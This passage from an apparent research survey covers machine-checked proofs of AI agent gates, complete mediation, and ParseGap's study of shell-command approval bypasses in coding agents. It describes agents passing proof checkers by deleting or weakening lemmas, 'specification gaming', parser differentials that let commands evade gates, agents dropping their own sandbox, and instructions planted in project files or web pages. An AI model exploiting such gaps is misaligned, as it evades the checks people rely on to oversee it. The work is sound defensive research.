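Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of their targets, mostly on easier material. On reglang, previous language-model provers proved only about one lemma in eight. The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, and no human expert intervened.

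The first three libraries are public, so the model may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues reply that the new proofs differ from the originals, apart from trivial one-line ones, and that the 72 Lean lemmas had no existing Lean proofs for the model to memorize. A more important limit is that people had already written the statements and definitions in the Coq libraries and knew that the lemmas were true. The developer of a new gate has to write the statements and definitions first, and doesn't know in advance whether the lemmas are true.

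An agent that can edit the file can get Coq to accept it without proving a difficult lemma, by deleting the lemma or replacing it with a weaker one. Aria therefore blocks edits that add an axiom or mark a lemma as accepted without proof, and it checks after every turn that the target lemma is still there and unchanged. Kan and colleagues conclude that a sound checker is "necessary but not sufficient".

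Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes a similar experience with CertiRocq, a verified compiler for Rocq programs. Claude Code wrote the correctness proof for one of the compiler's transformations, with human guidance but no human-written proof code. It used the proof of a closely related transformation as a template, which had taken experts several months to write.

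### The bugs around lean-zip

As proofs get easier to produce, more programs will come with one. An early example is lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct without human help. One of the main theorems is that compressing any block of data smaller than 1 GB, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original. A June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers gives a later version, in which the caller chooses the size limit.

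*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author first removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program 105,823,818 times. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

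One bug was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each file inside it, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking whether the archive was long enough to contain the file. A tiny archive that listed an enormous size could therefore crash the program. lean-zip has no theorems about this parser.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. When a program requests an array, the runtime adds a few bytes to the requested size for its own records. If the request is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to a small number. The runtime then reserves too little memory, and later reading a file into the array can write past the end of that memory. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean and a fix was awaiting review.

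Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, not a malicious archive made by someone else. The theorem also concerns functions in Lean's logic, where a request for memory cannot fail. On a real computer, the runtime has to provide that memory, and the proof assumes that it does so correctly. The same missing check exposed both bugs, because the parser passed the false size straight to the runtime.

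The theorem also does not require the program to compress anything, since a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. This is not a defect in lean-zip, which also has proofs about the compression format and passed a test suite, but a buyer would need to read more than one theorem.

The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it is partly due to Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors even in programs with no theorems about them. Claude, which assessed the code without knowing about the proofs, also credited the type system.

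### From Rust to F*

lean-zip's code and proofs are in the same language. To verify a Rust program, engineers often translate it into a prover's language first, and the proof then concerns the translation. Cryspen's tool hax, which produced the proofs for libcrux, translates Rust into F*, a language for writing and proving programs. It works in 35 steps, which remove loops, changeable variables and other features of Rust. Nobody has proved that these steps preserve the program's meaning.

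Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, identifies three classes of mismatch between the Rust program and the F* version.

The first is "translation infidelity", where the translation changes something that matters for security. F* requires a number that gets smaller each time a loop repeats, to prove that the loop ends. If the developer supplied no such number for a `while` loop, hax used the constant 0. Because 0 never gets smaller, F* could not use the loop's contents to prove anything. In ML-DSA, a loop discards candidate signatures that would leak information about the secret key, and F* could not distinguish this loop from one that kept exactly those candidates.

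Arithmetic can also differ between the model and the released program. When a number becomes too large for its type, a Rust program stops in debug mode but silently wraps the number around in release mode. hax models the debug behavior. If every caller respects the function's precondition, the proof rules out overflow and the difference does not matter. If unverified code breaks the precondition, the released program can continue with a wrong number, which the model does not allow for.

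"Unverifiable trust boundaries" are a different problem, because the translation may be accurate but the prover has too little information. hax's library declares 113 operations without defining them, about 19% of its model of integers. One of them rotates the bits of a number. F* can infer that the result is a number of the same type, but not which one. A cipher that rotated by 15 places instead of 16 would therefore pass the same proof. Standard test data would expose that particular mistake, because the cipher's output would be wrong.

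Kobeissi calls the remaining class "specification gaming". Developers can write an assumption that has no effect in Rust but becomes an axiom in F*. In one example, the code sets a secret-key bit that it should clear, and the next line assumes that the bit is clear. The two statements contradict each other, so F* can prove anything from them.

Kobeissi wrote five example programs to demonstrate these mismatches. The ones with the overflow, the undefined rotation and the false assumption passed full verification. The two with `while` loops did not, which Symbolic Software attributes to an unrelated limitation of F*. Symbolic Software also says that projects usually tell F* to accept such modules without full verification. The loop problem is therefore most dangerous for users who do not know about that exception. The examples show that the mismatches are possible, but not how common they are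 in deployed code.

Symbolic Software also found that hax provides "genuine verification" for loops with fixed bounds, simple arithmetic and arrays of known size. It notified hax's maintainers before publication and said the loop default could be fixed with one line of code. The library could define its missing operations, as HACL* already does for rotations. But hax discards information about references (Rust's safe form of pointers) and does not model the cleanup code that runs when a program finishes with a value. To fix these last two gaps, hax would have to start from a later stage of the Rust compiler, as the translator Aeneas does.

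Other projects explicitly assume that translation is correct. The Ethereum Foundation lists translation in the trusted base for proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Those proofs rely on two translations into Lean, one from Rust and one from a formal description of RISC-V.

### When the proof checker is wrong

All of these proofs also depend on the checker. Until July 2026, Lean's kernel had a bug that allowed it to accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Ramana Kumar discovered the bug, according to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026). Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram, code that builds definitions and proofs automatically. The kernel did not fully check one unusual kind of nested data type, so a metaprogram could use that type to bypass the type checker. The attack worked even with comparator, a Lean tool for checking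 proofs from untrusted sources. Lean released the fix on 28 July, but the notes do not show how long it took because they omit the date of Kumar's discovery.

The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of code review. In September, the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explained that the kernel was not at fault. Lean can evaluate an expression by following the definitions in its logic, or by compiling and running it and accepting the result. For a function that extracts part of a text, an extremely large starting position gave an empty text under the definition but the whole text in the compiled code. Together, these results could be used to "prove" that an empty text was not empty, and from that contradiction any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

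As in hax, the mathematical definition and the running code had different meanings. Lean's developers merged a fix for the associated memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and fixed the disagreement itself five days after the report.

A careful user could have caught the false proof without knowing about the bug. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list for this theorem included an extra axiom for the compiled evaluation. Anyone who accepts that axiom adds the compiler to the trusted computing base.

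The July bug was harder to detect because it was in the kernel itself. Independent checkers help detect such bugs. Programmers who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a disagreement between checkers can reveal a bug in one of them. Lean's presentation lists several checkers, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. nanoda did not have the July bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug shortly before, after an independent report.

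A second checker therefore helps more against accidental errors than against deliberately false proofs. Suppose two checkers each accept one faulty proof in 10,000, and their bugs are unrelated. An accidental error would get past both about once in 100 million cases, but someone who knows both bugs can write a proof that gets past both every time.

AI agents fall somewhere between these cases. An agent may not intend to deceive anyone, but it keeps trying until the checker accepts something, and it may find a loophole. Kleppmann's argument works well for accidental errors but is weaker against a long search for anything that passes. A team that uses agents to prove properties of a gate should therefore treat the proofs as untrusted. It should keep the theorem's statement in a file the agents cannot edit, inspect the list of axioms, and use current versions of at least two checkers.

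### Are agent gates small enough?

A gate's decision code is small compared with the programs that Claude verified. Khan's attempt with Kani failed on the standard library's collections, but in a proof about compiled code, these are only more machine instructions. They would make the proof longer, though Claude handled 18,000 instructions.

Anthropic's method proves that no assertion fails, so it could even cover the airline rule. A developer could write a fuzz test that turns its input into a series of requests, sends them to the gate's decision function and asserts that every released cancellation follows a clean check on the same reservation. A successful proof would cover every series of requests that fits in 64 MB.

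A real gate differs from a fuzz test in two ways that make the proof harder. A fuzz test handles one input and exits, while a gate may run for months and accumulate a history longer than any fixed limit. Removing the limit would require an invariant like the one Khan proved for SoundGate's abstract model. A gate also receives requests from several threads. SoundGate's lock would let a single-threaded proof cover its decisions, but the proof would still assume that the lock works. Proving the lock correct may also be feasible, since the RustBelt lemmas that Aria proved include 56 about two of Rust's standard locks.

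Blockchain developers have verified a component that resembles a gate. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on reserve balance, a check on transactions in the Monad blockchain. The company first proved a model of the check and later verified its C++ code. It uses the case to illustrate the design errors a proof can catch and those it can miss "when an implementation diverges from a proved model".

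Work on agent scaffolds has so far been more useful for finding bugs than for establishing correctness. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of code changes fixing bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real but note that such a run does not show whether the code is correct. In this experiment, a language model also wrote the formal model and the specification.

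A code-level proof of a gate's decision function looks feasible with the tools of late 2026, but SoundGate and the Cedar engine in AgentCore do not yet have one. Writing a specification that covers crashes, retries and long histories is probably harder, because an agent that writes proofs cannot decide what the airline wants to happen in those cases.

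## Does every action pass through the gate?

A gate can check only the actions that reach it, even if its code has been completely proved correct. The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, found that commercial operating systems could not withstand a user who deliberately tried to break in. These systems limited which parts of memory a user's program could access, but they usually suspended the limits for their own code. An attacker who got the operating system to act on their behalf could therefore reach any data. Checking all of this privileged code was practically impossible because an operating system had more than 100,000 instructions.

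Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every access a program attempts with what its user is allowed to do. It has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, including those by the operating system.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test. Anderson equates this with being able to prove it correct.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation as one of its eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle explicitly includes start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For the airline, that would cover the code that resends failed requests after a crash and the script an engineer runs at night to repair bookings.

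Another of their principles, that a system should refuse access unless something explicitly permits it, helps explain why gaps in mediation last so long. A mistake in such a system usually blocks legitimate work, and somebody soon complains. In a system that allows everything except what is on a list of prohibitions, a mistake usually allows too much, and nobody notices in normal use. Engineers say that the first system fails closed and the second fails open.

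*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) lists complete mediation among the principles that "failed to thrive", whereas least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs, became a staple of security practice.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a mechanism that works by watching a program run can enforce only safety properties. The mechanism has access only to what has happened so far, so that record must be enough to determine whether the next action would break the rule. Basin and colleagues (2012) give the example of rules that allow or refuse access depending on earlier actions. The airline rule is of this kind.

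The result assumes complete mediation. According to *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides that includes the theorem, the monitor "gets control on every policy-relevant event". The monitor must also be able to block the event. For example, a gate could not enforce a rule that no flight leaves while a cancellation is waiting for approval, because it cannot stop a flight from leaving, even if it is notified of the departure.

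### The condition in the theorem

Khan states SoundGate's guarantee as a conditional:

```
IF     every tool acts on the outside world only after
       SoundGate has released that action
THEN   every run has SoundGate's four properties
```

The proofs show that the safety guarantees hold if every action passes through the gate, and engineers have to make sure that every action does. If one tool bypasses the gate, the theorem is still correct but no longer applies to the system. Neither SoundGate's own log nor SOTERIA's trace would reveal the bypass.

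Khan also calls the condition necessary, because every violation in the experiments came from an action that bypassed mediation. This claim is slightly too strong. A system with an unwrapped tool fails the condition, but the four properties can still hold if the agent never uses that tool when doing so would violate one of them, though the airline would be relying on luck.

Khan answers the objection that the theorem is empty because it amounts to saying that a gate enforcing four properties enforces four properties. The hard part, Khan argues, is keeping those properties when requests arrive at the same time, when the number of runs has no limit, and when the gate restarts after a crash. The verification also exposed defects that nobody could have found by reading the four properties. This is a good answer for the gate's code, because an empty theorem would not have exposed any bugs. It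 does not make the theorem's "if" condition any more likely to hold, and Khan does not claim to have proved that condition.

A stronger objection is that the argument is circular. SoundGate exists because agent frameworks let actions run without waiting for a decision, so the same frameworks might let actions run without waiting for SoundGate. For wrapped tools, there is a convincing reply. A framework may start a tool too early, start it twice or leave it running after a cancellation, but it cannot change the order of the code inside a wrapped tool, which requests a release before it acts. Unwrapped tools don't request a release, so the reply doesn't apply to them.

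### Wrappers and a code checker

A wrapper is a short piece of code that requests a release from SoundGate before a tool acts. Khan's wrapper took 22 lines of Python or 42 lines of JavaScript and required no changes to the frameworks' source code. When Khan killed the gate mid-session, the wrapper blocked the next action.

Wrapping a tool takes little effort. The main difficulty, as Khan acknowledges, is finding every tool in a large codebase that needs a wrapper. A forgotten wrapper fails open, so the tool works as it always did and no error message appears.

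Someone also has to decide which tools count as having an effect. Khan leaves out tools that only read data or check a status. This makes sense for a tool that looks up a seat map, but it is riskier for one that fetches web pages, because the address it requests can carry a customer's data to somebody else's server.

To catch forgotten wrappers, Khan provides a linter, a program that examines source code without running it. Developers give it a list of functions that have outside effects, and it flags any direct call to them outside a wrapper. It cannot inspect the internals of third-party libraries or follow calls determined only at run time. It also depends on the list, and a developer who forgot that a function sends email may well have left it off. If the linter misses a call, the forgotten wrapper still fails open.

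### Limits set by the operating system

The operating system can make mediation depend less on developers remembering to wrap each tool. Khan confines the process that runs the tools so that it can reach only the gate's network address. One version gives the process a private network with no outside connection, and another has the operating system's kernel refuse connections to any other address. In both versions, a tool that a developer forgot to wrap fails closed. It gets an error when it tries to contact an outside service, and somebody notices the first time the agent uses it.

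Khan reran SoundGate's tests for five Python frameworks inside the private network. All passed, and the kernel refused connections from an unwrapped tool. But these tests did not depend on any outside service, so a released action never had to leave the private network. A real payment tool has to contact the payment company after the gate releases its action. If the tool can reach only the gate, a component outside the confinement must make that call, and that component becomes part of the trusted computing base.

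Network limits also do not stop a tool from writing a file that another program acts on, or from passing a message to a program on the same machine. Khan blocks these routes with a separate kernel filter. In a test, a stand-in for an unwrapped tool tried to write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without the filter and failed with it, while requests to the gate still got through.

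Many tools need to write files, so Khan also tested a finer control that permits writing only inside one folder. The kernel allows writes to that folder without a check by the gate, so an unwrapped tool can still make them. This is harmless if only the agent uses the folder, but if another program publishes whatever appears there, an unwrapped tool can publish without passing through the gate.

| Method | What it covers | What it leaves out | A forgotten wrapper |
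|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Tools that developers have wrapped | All other tools | Fails open |
| Linter | Direct calls to listed functions | Calls chosen at run time, third-party code | Fails open if the linter misses it |
| Network limits | Network connections from the confined process | Files, local messages, shared memory | Fails closed for network actions |
| File and local limits | File writes, local connections, shared memory | Writes to a permitted folder | Fails closed outside that folder |

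Khan built the operating-system limits only for Linux. On other systems, developers would have to use wrappers and the linter, or confinement features that Khan has not tested. The limits also depend on the kernel working correctly and the tool being unable to gain higher privileges.

### Alignment contracts

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) states the mediation condition more formally. The paper concerns agents that look for weaknesses in websites by attacking them with the owner's permission. These agents need a precise boundary because the same request can be legitimate against one server and a crime against another.

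Their contracts apply to events. An event records the type of effect, its details, the time and the agent responsible. For testing websites, there are three types: network requests, file access and running programs. A gate may allow an event only if it meets five conditions:

- Its target is in scope.
- The contract allows this kind of effect.
- The contract does not forbid it, since a prohibition overrides a permission.
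- It stays within every budget.
- Any data it declares as leaving the system goes to an approved destination.

The budget condition depends on the record of earlier events. For a resource r with limit B(r), a new event e after events e₁, …, eₙ must satisfy

cost_r(e) + cost_r(e₁) + … + cost_r(eₙ) ≤ B(r)

In the paper's example, a client permits up to 10,000 requests to subdomains of example.com. The agent may read pages but not submit data, and it may send its findings only to the operator's dashboard. If a malicious page contains instructions to send the findings elsewhere, the gate blocks the transfer because the destination is out of scope.

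The main theorem is that, for every finite sequence P of proposed events, the events the gate lets through satisfy the contract C:

Run_C(P) ⊨ C

The proof is a short induction like the one for the airline's log of cancellations, with five conditions to check before the gate adds an event. The objection about empty theorems is stronger here than for SoundGate, because the gate in this theorem is a mathematical function that handles one event at a time, with no threads, crashes or retries that could break it. The paper is more useful for stating exactly what must be true for the theorem to apply to a real system.

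David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption. It treats everything the agent can do to the outside world as a finite set of effect types. Every real effect within the chosen types must correspond to an event, and the gate must handle that event before the effect happens. This gives a deployment three obligations:

- **Event-mapping completeness:** a correct event represents each real effect. A request to one server must not appear in the record as a request to another.
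- **Mediation coverage:** each event reaches the gate in time, and the effect cannot happen after a refusal.
- **Disclosure extraction:** the event lists every flow of data that the deployment has chosen to control.

Lean checked the paper's formal core but verified none of these. David and colleagues call them "deployment obligations, not mechanized lemmas" and publish a table showing what Lean checked for each theorem and which assumptions remain.

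The lemma `eoa_from_safe` in the table takes as a premise that every safe system satisfies the Effect Observability Assumption, and concludes that a particular safe system does too. Lean therefore did not derive the assumption from something simpler, although the lemma's name might suggest that it did. The paper also includes a concrete model of a deployment, in which "safe" means that a flag for mediation is set to true, but an engineer still has to find out whether the flag should be true.

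### Where to put the gate

Enforcing contracts about web requests involves a tradeoff between coverage and detail. The kernel is a good place to catch every connection, but web traffic is usually encrypted before it gets there. A kernel check can identify which server the agent is contacting, but not whether the agent is reading a page or submitting a form. To enforce that distinction, David and colleagues require a gate that can inspect the request before encryption, such as a tool wrapper or a web proxy. A deployment may therefore need both kernel limits to force traffic through the gate and a wrapper or proxy to provide the details of each request.

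It would be simpler to inspect each new tool in advance and reject any that could ever attempt something forbidden. No method can do this correctly for every tool. Suppose that for any program x, someone writes a tool Tₓ that runs x and attempts a forbidden action if x finishes. Then

x finishes ⇔ Tₓ attempts a forbidden action

A perfect inspector could therefore determine whether any program eventually finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for all programs. An inspector can still err on the side of caution and reject some harmless tools. But David and colleagues conclude that if agents can acquire new tools while they work, those tools must run in a sandbox that preserves complete mediation. The theorem does not apply if a tool bypasses the gate, for instance by accessing hardware directly.

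### Effects inside an approved tool

A wrapped tool can also do more than its request describes. Suppose the airline's cancellation tool cancels the trip, refunds the fare and emails the passenger. If it submits only one request, "cancel RES123", the gate makes one decision for three effects. Khan treats an effect as unmediated if the tool did not submit it to the gate, even if the tool obtained a release for another effect.

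Redirects create the same problem in web testing. In David and colleagues' example, the agent requests a page from an approved server, which redirects it to a server outside the contract. The gate allows the original request, but following the redirect is a new event, which the gate refuses. This works only if the gate receives both events. Many web libraries follow redirects automatically, so a wrapper around the whole tool might send only the original address to the gate.

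Splitting an action into separate requests solves part of the problem. Card payments often have two stages, in which the bank reserves the money and the merchant later collects it. Khan recommends a separate release for each externally visible stage. However, SoundGate cannot undo an earlier stage. If a person approves the reservation and rejects the collection, the customer's money stays reserved until other software cancels the reservation.

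Even a single effect can have contents that the gate never checks. SoundGate receives a key, not the action itself, so a tool with a release for "refund order 17" could refund any amount. Khan suggests, as one option, building the key from the action's arguments. Refunds of $50 and $500 would then be different actions, provided the tool uses the same arguments that went into the key. Alignment contracts include more detail but leave out the contents of messages and files, so two emails to the same approved address can produce identical events even if one contains a stolen password.

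For a tool with one narrow function, a developer can list its effects and submit each one to the gate. This is harder for a shell command, because the permitted program may start other programs or write files that its name does not suggest.

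## Does the gate read a command as the shell does?

A typical coding agent's gate parses a shell command with its own code to decide whether to allow it. The agent then passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. If the two readings differ, the shell can run something that the gate never checked.

This is a parser differential, and it can happen even if the gate's code has been completely proved correct. Suppose the airline lets its agent move bookings only to dates in April, and the agent requests a change to 04/05/2027. A gate that puts the month first reads this as April 5 and allows it. If the booking system puts the day first, it moves the passenger to May 4. The proof that the gate never allows a date outside April still holds, because the gate read the date as April 5.

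Let G(s) be the gate's reading of a text s, and B(s) the shell's. A proof about the gate establishes

gate allows s ⇒ G(s) obeys the policy

but the user needs

gate allows s ⇒ B(s) obeys the policy

The obvious way to get from one to the other is to show that G(s) = B(s) for every text s the gate allows. This is very hard for Bash, the most common shell on Linux. Bash replaces variables with their values and patterns with matching file names, so the same text can mean different things in different folders. Each program that Bash starts then interprets its own arguments.

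### From network monitors to web servers

Network security had this problem long before coding agents existed. An intrusion detection system copies the packets on a network and searches them for signs of an attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that the system has to predict how the receiving machine will treat each packet, often without enough information to do so. For instance, the receiver may run out of memory and drop a packet that the detection system counts as delivered.

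Attackers can exploit the difference in two ways. In an insertion attack, they send extra packets that only the monitor accepts, so meaningless letters break up the word it is searching for. In an evasion attack, the receiver accepts a packet that the monitor ignores. Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular commercial systems and found all four vulnerable to both attacks.

*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) argues that writing a better monitor solves only part of the problem. When two packets contradict each other, some operating systems keep the earlier data and others keep the later data, so no single rule is right for every receiver. The paper proposes a normalizer, a device that rewrites ambiguous traffic before it reaches the monitor or the receiver, so that both get data with only one possible reading. It identifies more than 70 such corrections, as well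 as an ambiguity that normalization could not resolve.

Web requests often pass through a firewall or cache before reaching the server, which creates the same opportunity. Segal (2005), in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire*, announced an attack called HTTP request smuggling, in which two devices parse the same data into different sets of requests. A firewall can then let a request through without identifying it as one. Verdi's crash on a partly delivered request came from a similar error about where one request ends.

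Request smuggling is still a problem more than 20 years later. *Security Considerations for Optimistic Protocol Transitions in HTTP/1.1* (Schwartz, 2026), an internet standard, adds rules for programs that switch to a new protocol before the server has agreed. If the server refuses the switch, it may treat data in the new protocol as another web request. In HTTP/1.1, the only sign that a new request has started is that the previous one has ended. Later versions of HTTP label each request explicitly and are not vulnerable to this attack. PortSwigger's *HTTP/1.1 must die* argues that moving to the later versions will eliminate request smuggling, which repairing individual programs will never do.

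### Command approval in coding agents

Coding agents have quickly repeated this history. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counts 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass the approval of shell commands. Of these, 113 concern the open-source agent OpenClaw, and the other 58 concern ten mainstream products. The counts show that such flaws are common, but they are a poor guide to which agent is safest because they partly depend on how closely people examined each product.

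Two of the flaws that Anthropic has fixed in Claude Code are typical. OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) describes a parsing error that allowed an untrusted command to run without the user's confirmation. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes parsing errors that bypassed the check for read-only commands and could let an attacker run arbitrary code. To exploit either flaw reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into Claude Code's context window. The advisories give severity scores of 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10.

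### How ParseGap tests a gate

Li's ParseGap tests for such flaws systematically by comparing a gate's decision with what happens when Bash runs the command. It is a differential test, like the comparisons of SoundGate and Cedar with their models. Li applied it to eight coding agents that pass the approved text to a shell: Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

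For each command, ParseGap runs the vendor's unmodified checker and records whether it allows the command. Separately, it runs the command with Bash in an isolated container without network access. It records every program that starts and every lasting change to the monitored files, then resets the container's workspace.

The main tests used a read-only policy, which allows a short list of programs for inspecting files and prohibits any lasting change to the files. ParseGap reports a violation if the checker allows a command whose recorded effects break the policy. Li started with 4,546 candidate attacks in six collections and kept the 4,174 that did something prohibited when Bash ran them. A checker therefore gets no credit for blocking a malformed command that would have done nothing.

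Li traced the violations to 17 root causes:

| Kind of fault | Root causes |
|---|---|
| The checker parsed the command differently from Bash | 7 |
| A user's rule overrode a check that had already raised a concern | 1 |
| An allowed program could cause harm through its arguments, its environment or redirected output | 5 |
| The agent removed its own sandbox or misjudged which commands were dangerous | 2 |
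| The agent's default settings for unattended use were permissive | 2 |

Li reported the new flaws to vendors and maintainers on November 22, 2026, gave them 90 days to make repairs, and withheld the exact inputs that trigger the unpatched ones.

### Parsing, arguments and confinement

The study distinguishes three boundaries where a gate's decision can come apart from the effects of a command.

Defects at the parsing boundary occur when the checker and Bash differ in where they split commands or how they read the words in them. For example, a parsing library that two of the agents use sometimes treated a second command as part of the first command's text. Neither agent then applied its rules to the second command, even if the user had explicitly prohibited it.

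Better parsing helps a great deal. Of 968 attacks built from templates, the most permissive checker allowed 45.9% and the strictest allowed 0.9%.

The next boundary is between the shell and the programs it starts. Even when the checker reads a command as Bash does, a program for inspecting files may have an option that writes its output to a file or starts another program. A gate that approves the program by name also approves these uses. Li tested eight checkers on 55 such cases. Six allowed between 39 and 47, and the other two allowed 20 and 9. The agent whose checker allowed 20 already had 15 handwritten guards for particular programs.

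A perfect parser would not have prevented these violations, because there was no parsing error. An early prototype of Li's own gate had no rules about programs' arguments and allowed 32 of the 55.

The third boundary is confinement by the operating system. One agent had a read-only sandbox that prevented lasting changes in all 55 cases, but the agent ran a command without the sandbox if it matched one of the user's "allow" rules. With rules that allowed only inspection programs, 39 of the 55 cases would have run unconfined. A user who added such a rule to avoid repeated prompts would also have removed the protection against mistakes in the rule. Li calculated the 39 from the checker's decisions and confirmed in ten live trials that the sandbox was missing.

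### Trials with real models

A flaw in a checker matters less if no model proposes a command that exploits it. Li therefore ran all eight agents with each of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and asked them to run the problematic commands. All 16 combinations produced at least one prohibited effect. In 14, the agent had rules that should have prevented it. The other two involved an agent that allows shell commands by default when it runs unattended.

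Where such rules were in force, 56 of 66 trials succeeded. A gate blocked the original command in only two of the ten failures. In six others, the model never called the shell, and in the remaining two, it changed the command in a way that happened to trigger a request for approval.

Most of these trials used direct requests, so they show that the effects are possible but not how often they would happen in ordinary use. In a smaller test of two agents, Li put the instructions in a project file for the agent to find, as an attacker might. The prohibited effect occurred in 12 of 18 trials.

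### ShellPlan

Li's remedy, ShellPlan, follows the same principle as the normalizer and leaves only one reading:

```
Ordinary gate:  text -> gate's parser  -> decision
                text -> shell's parser -> action

ShellPlan:      text -> plan -> decision -> same plan -> action
```

ShellPlan supports only part of the Bash language. It translates the text once into a typed plan, a tree in which each command has a fixed program name, a list of arguments, and a list of files for input and output. If the text contains anything outside the supported part, ShellPlan escalates the command to a person rather than guessing at its meaning.

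It then checks every command in the plan. The policy must allow the program, and the arguments must fit a specification of what that program may do. ShellPlan has specifications for 20 common utilities. Each lists the permitted options, so ShellPlan rejects a dangerous option even if Li overlooked it.

If the plan passes, ShellPlan runs it without a shell. It fills in variables and file-name patterns itself, checks the resulting arguments again, and starts each program with exactly those arguments. It never changes the operating system's sandbox, so approving a plan cannot remove that protection.

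### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proved two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The single-interpretation theorem covers the programs that ShellPlan itself starts. If ShellPlan cannot translate a text, or the policy rejects the plan, ShellPlan runs none of the commands and opens none of their output files. If the policy accepts the plan, ShellPlan directly starts only the commands from that plan that have passed all the checks, plus a few fixed, read-only probes that the checks require. No part of the text goes to a shell, so the gate no longer needs a proof that G(s) = B(s).

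This theorem does not limit what a program does once it is running. The effect-containment theorem does, provided that ShellPlan has a specification for every program in the plan. It guarantees that no unexpected program starts, even indirectly, and that the plan writes only to approved output files. The exceptions are temporary files from sorting, updates to an index that the version-control system Git keeps, and whatever trusted helper programs do. It needs two assumptions:

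- The surroundings are trustworthy. An attacker may control the text that the agent reads and the files in the project folder, but not the installed programs, the settings outside that folder or the environment variables that ShellPlan inherits.
- The specified programs behave as their specifications describe. Given permitted arguments, they write no other files and start no untrusted programs, and they interpret their options in the same way as ShellPlan does.

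The last condition raises the original problem again, this time between ShellPlan and each program. ShellPlan has removed the shell's interpretation of the command, but each program still parses its own arguments. If ShellPlan treats a word as the name of a file to read and the program treats it as the name of a file to write, the theorem no longer applies.

This form of the problem is much smaller, and Li could test it directly. Across the 20 specifications, Li checked whether ShellPlan and the program agreed on which of 1,213 options take the next word as their value. An earlier version had nine mismatches, and the final one had none. Li also tested 85 permitted Git settings with nine Git commands each, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program. These results apply to the program versions Li tested, so an update could require a new check.

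Neither theorem covers confidentiality, so an approved command may read a private file outside the project folder and put its contents in the model's context. The effect-containment theorem also excludes programs without specifications, including the test runners that coding agents constantly need. A test runner executes the project's own code, which can do almost anything.

### Attacks blocked and work lost

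Under read-only policies, ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases. Some cases replay public advisories, but the project that built ShellPlan also assembled the attacks, and the count includes duplicates across collections. The result is strong evidence that ShellPlan blocks known kinds of attack, but weaker evidence that it would block new ones.

Li also ran ten models on a set of tasks with different gates. Attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a gate and in none with ShellPlan. The cost was in ordinary work:

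| Ordinary tasks completed | No gate | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Four smaller models | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| All ten models | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

The frontier models usually found another way to do the task when ShellPlan refused a command, while the smaller ones often did not. The test was also deliberately difficult, because 40 of the 100 tasks called for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. On the other 60, the totals were 49 with ShellPlan and 53 without a gate. Nobody was available to approve escalated commands, so every escalation became a refusal. With a person present, some of the tasks that failed would only have been interrupted for approval.

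A gate that used a language model as a judge completed more of the ordinary tasks, 87 of 100, but let six attacks through. It added a median of about six seconds per task, compared with 1.28 milliseconds for ShellPlan.

How much ShellPlan would interrupt real work depends heavily on how the agent writes its commands. Li registered predictions in advance, then replayed recorded sessions from two sources. In sessions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, it admitted none of 108. The OpenHands agent began every command by changing to the project folder, which ShellPlan does not support. A user of that agent would have had to approve every command, even harmless ones. Li suggests adding support for changing folders, which would help a lot but make the translator more complicated.

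Because ShellPlan replaces Bash, it also has to produce the same results. Its output matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons from the SWE-bench sessions. On a separate collection of shell commands, Li found one real mismatch, in which ShellPlan gave a command no input when Bash would have given it some. This contradicted the registered prediction of no mismatches. Nothing prohibited happened, but the agent got a wrong answer and might base its next action on it.

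### Three rounds of audit

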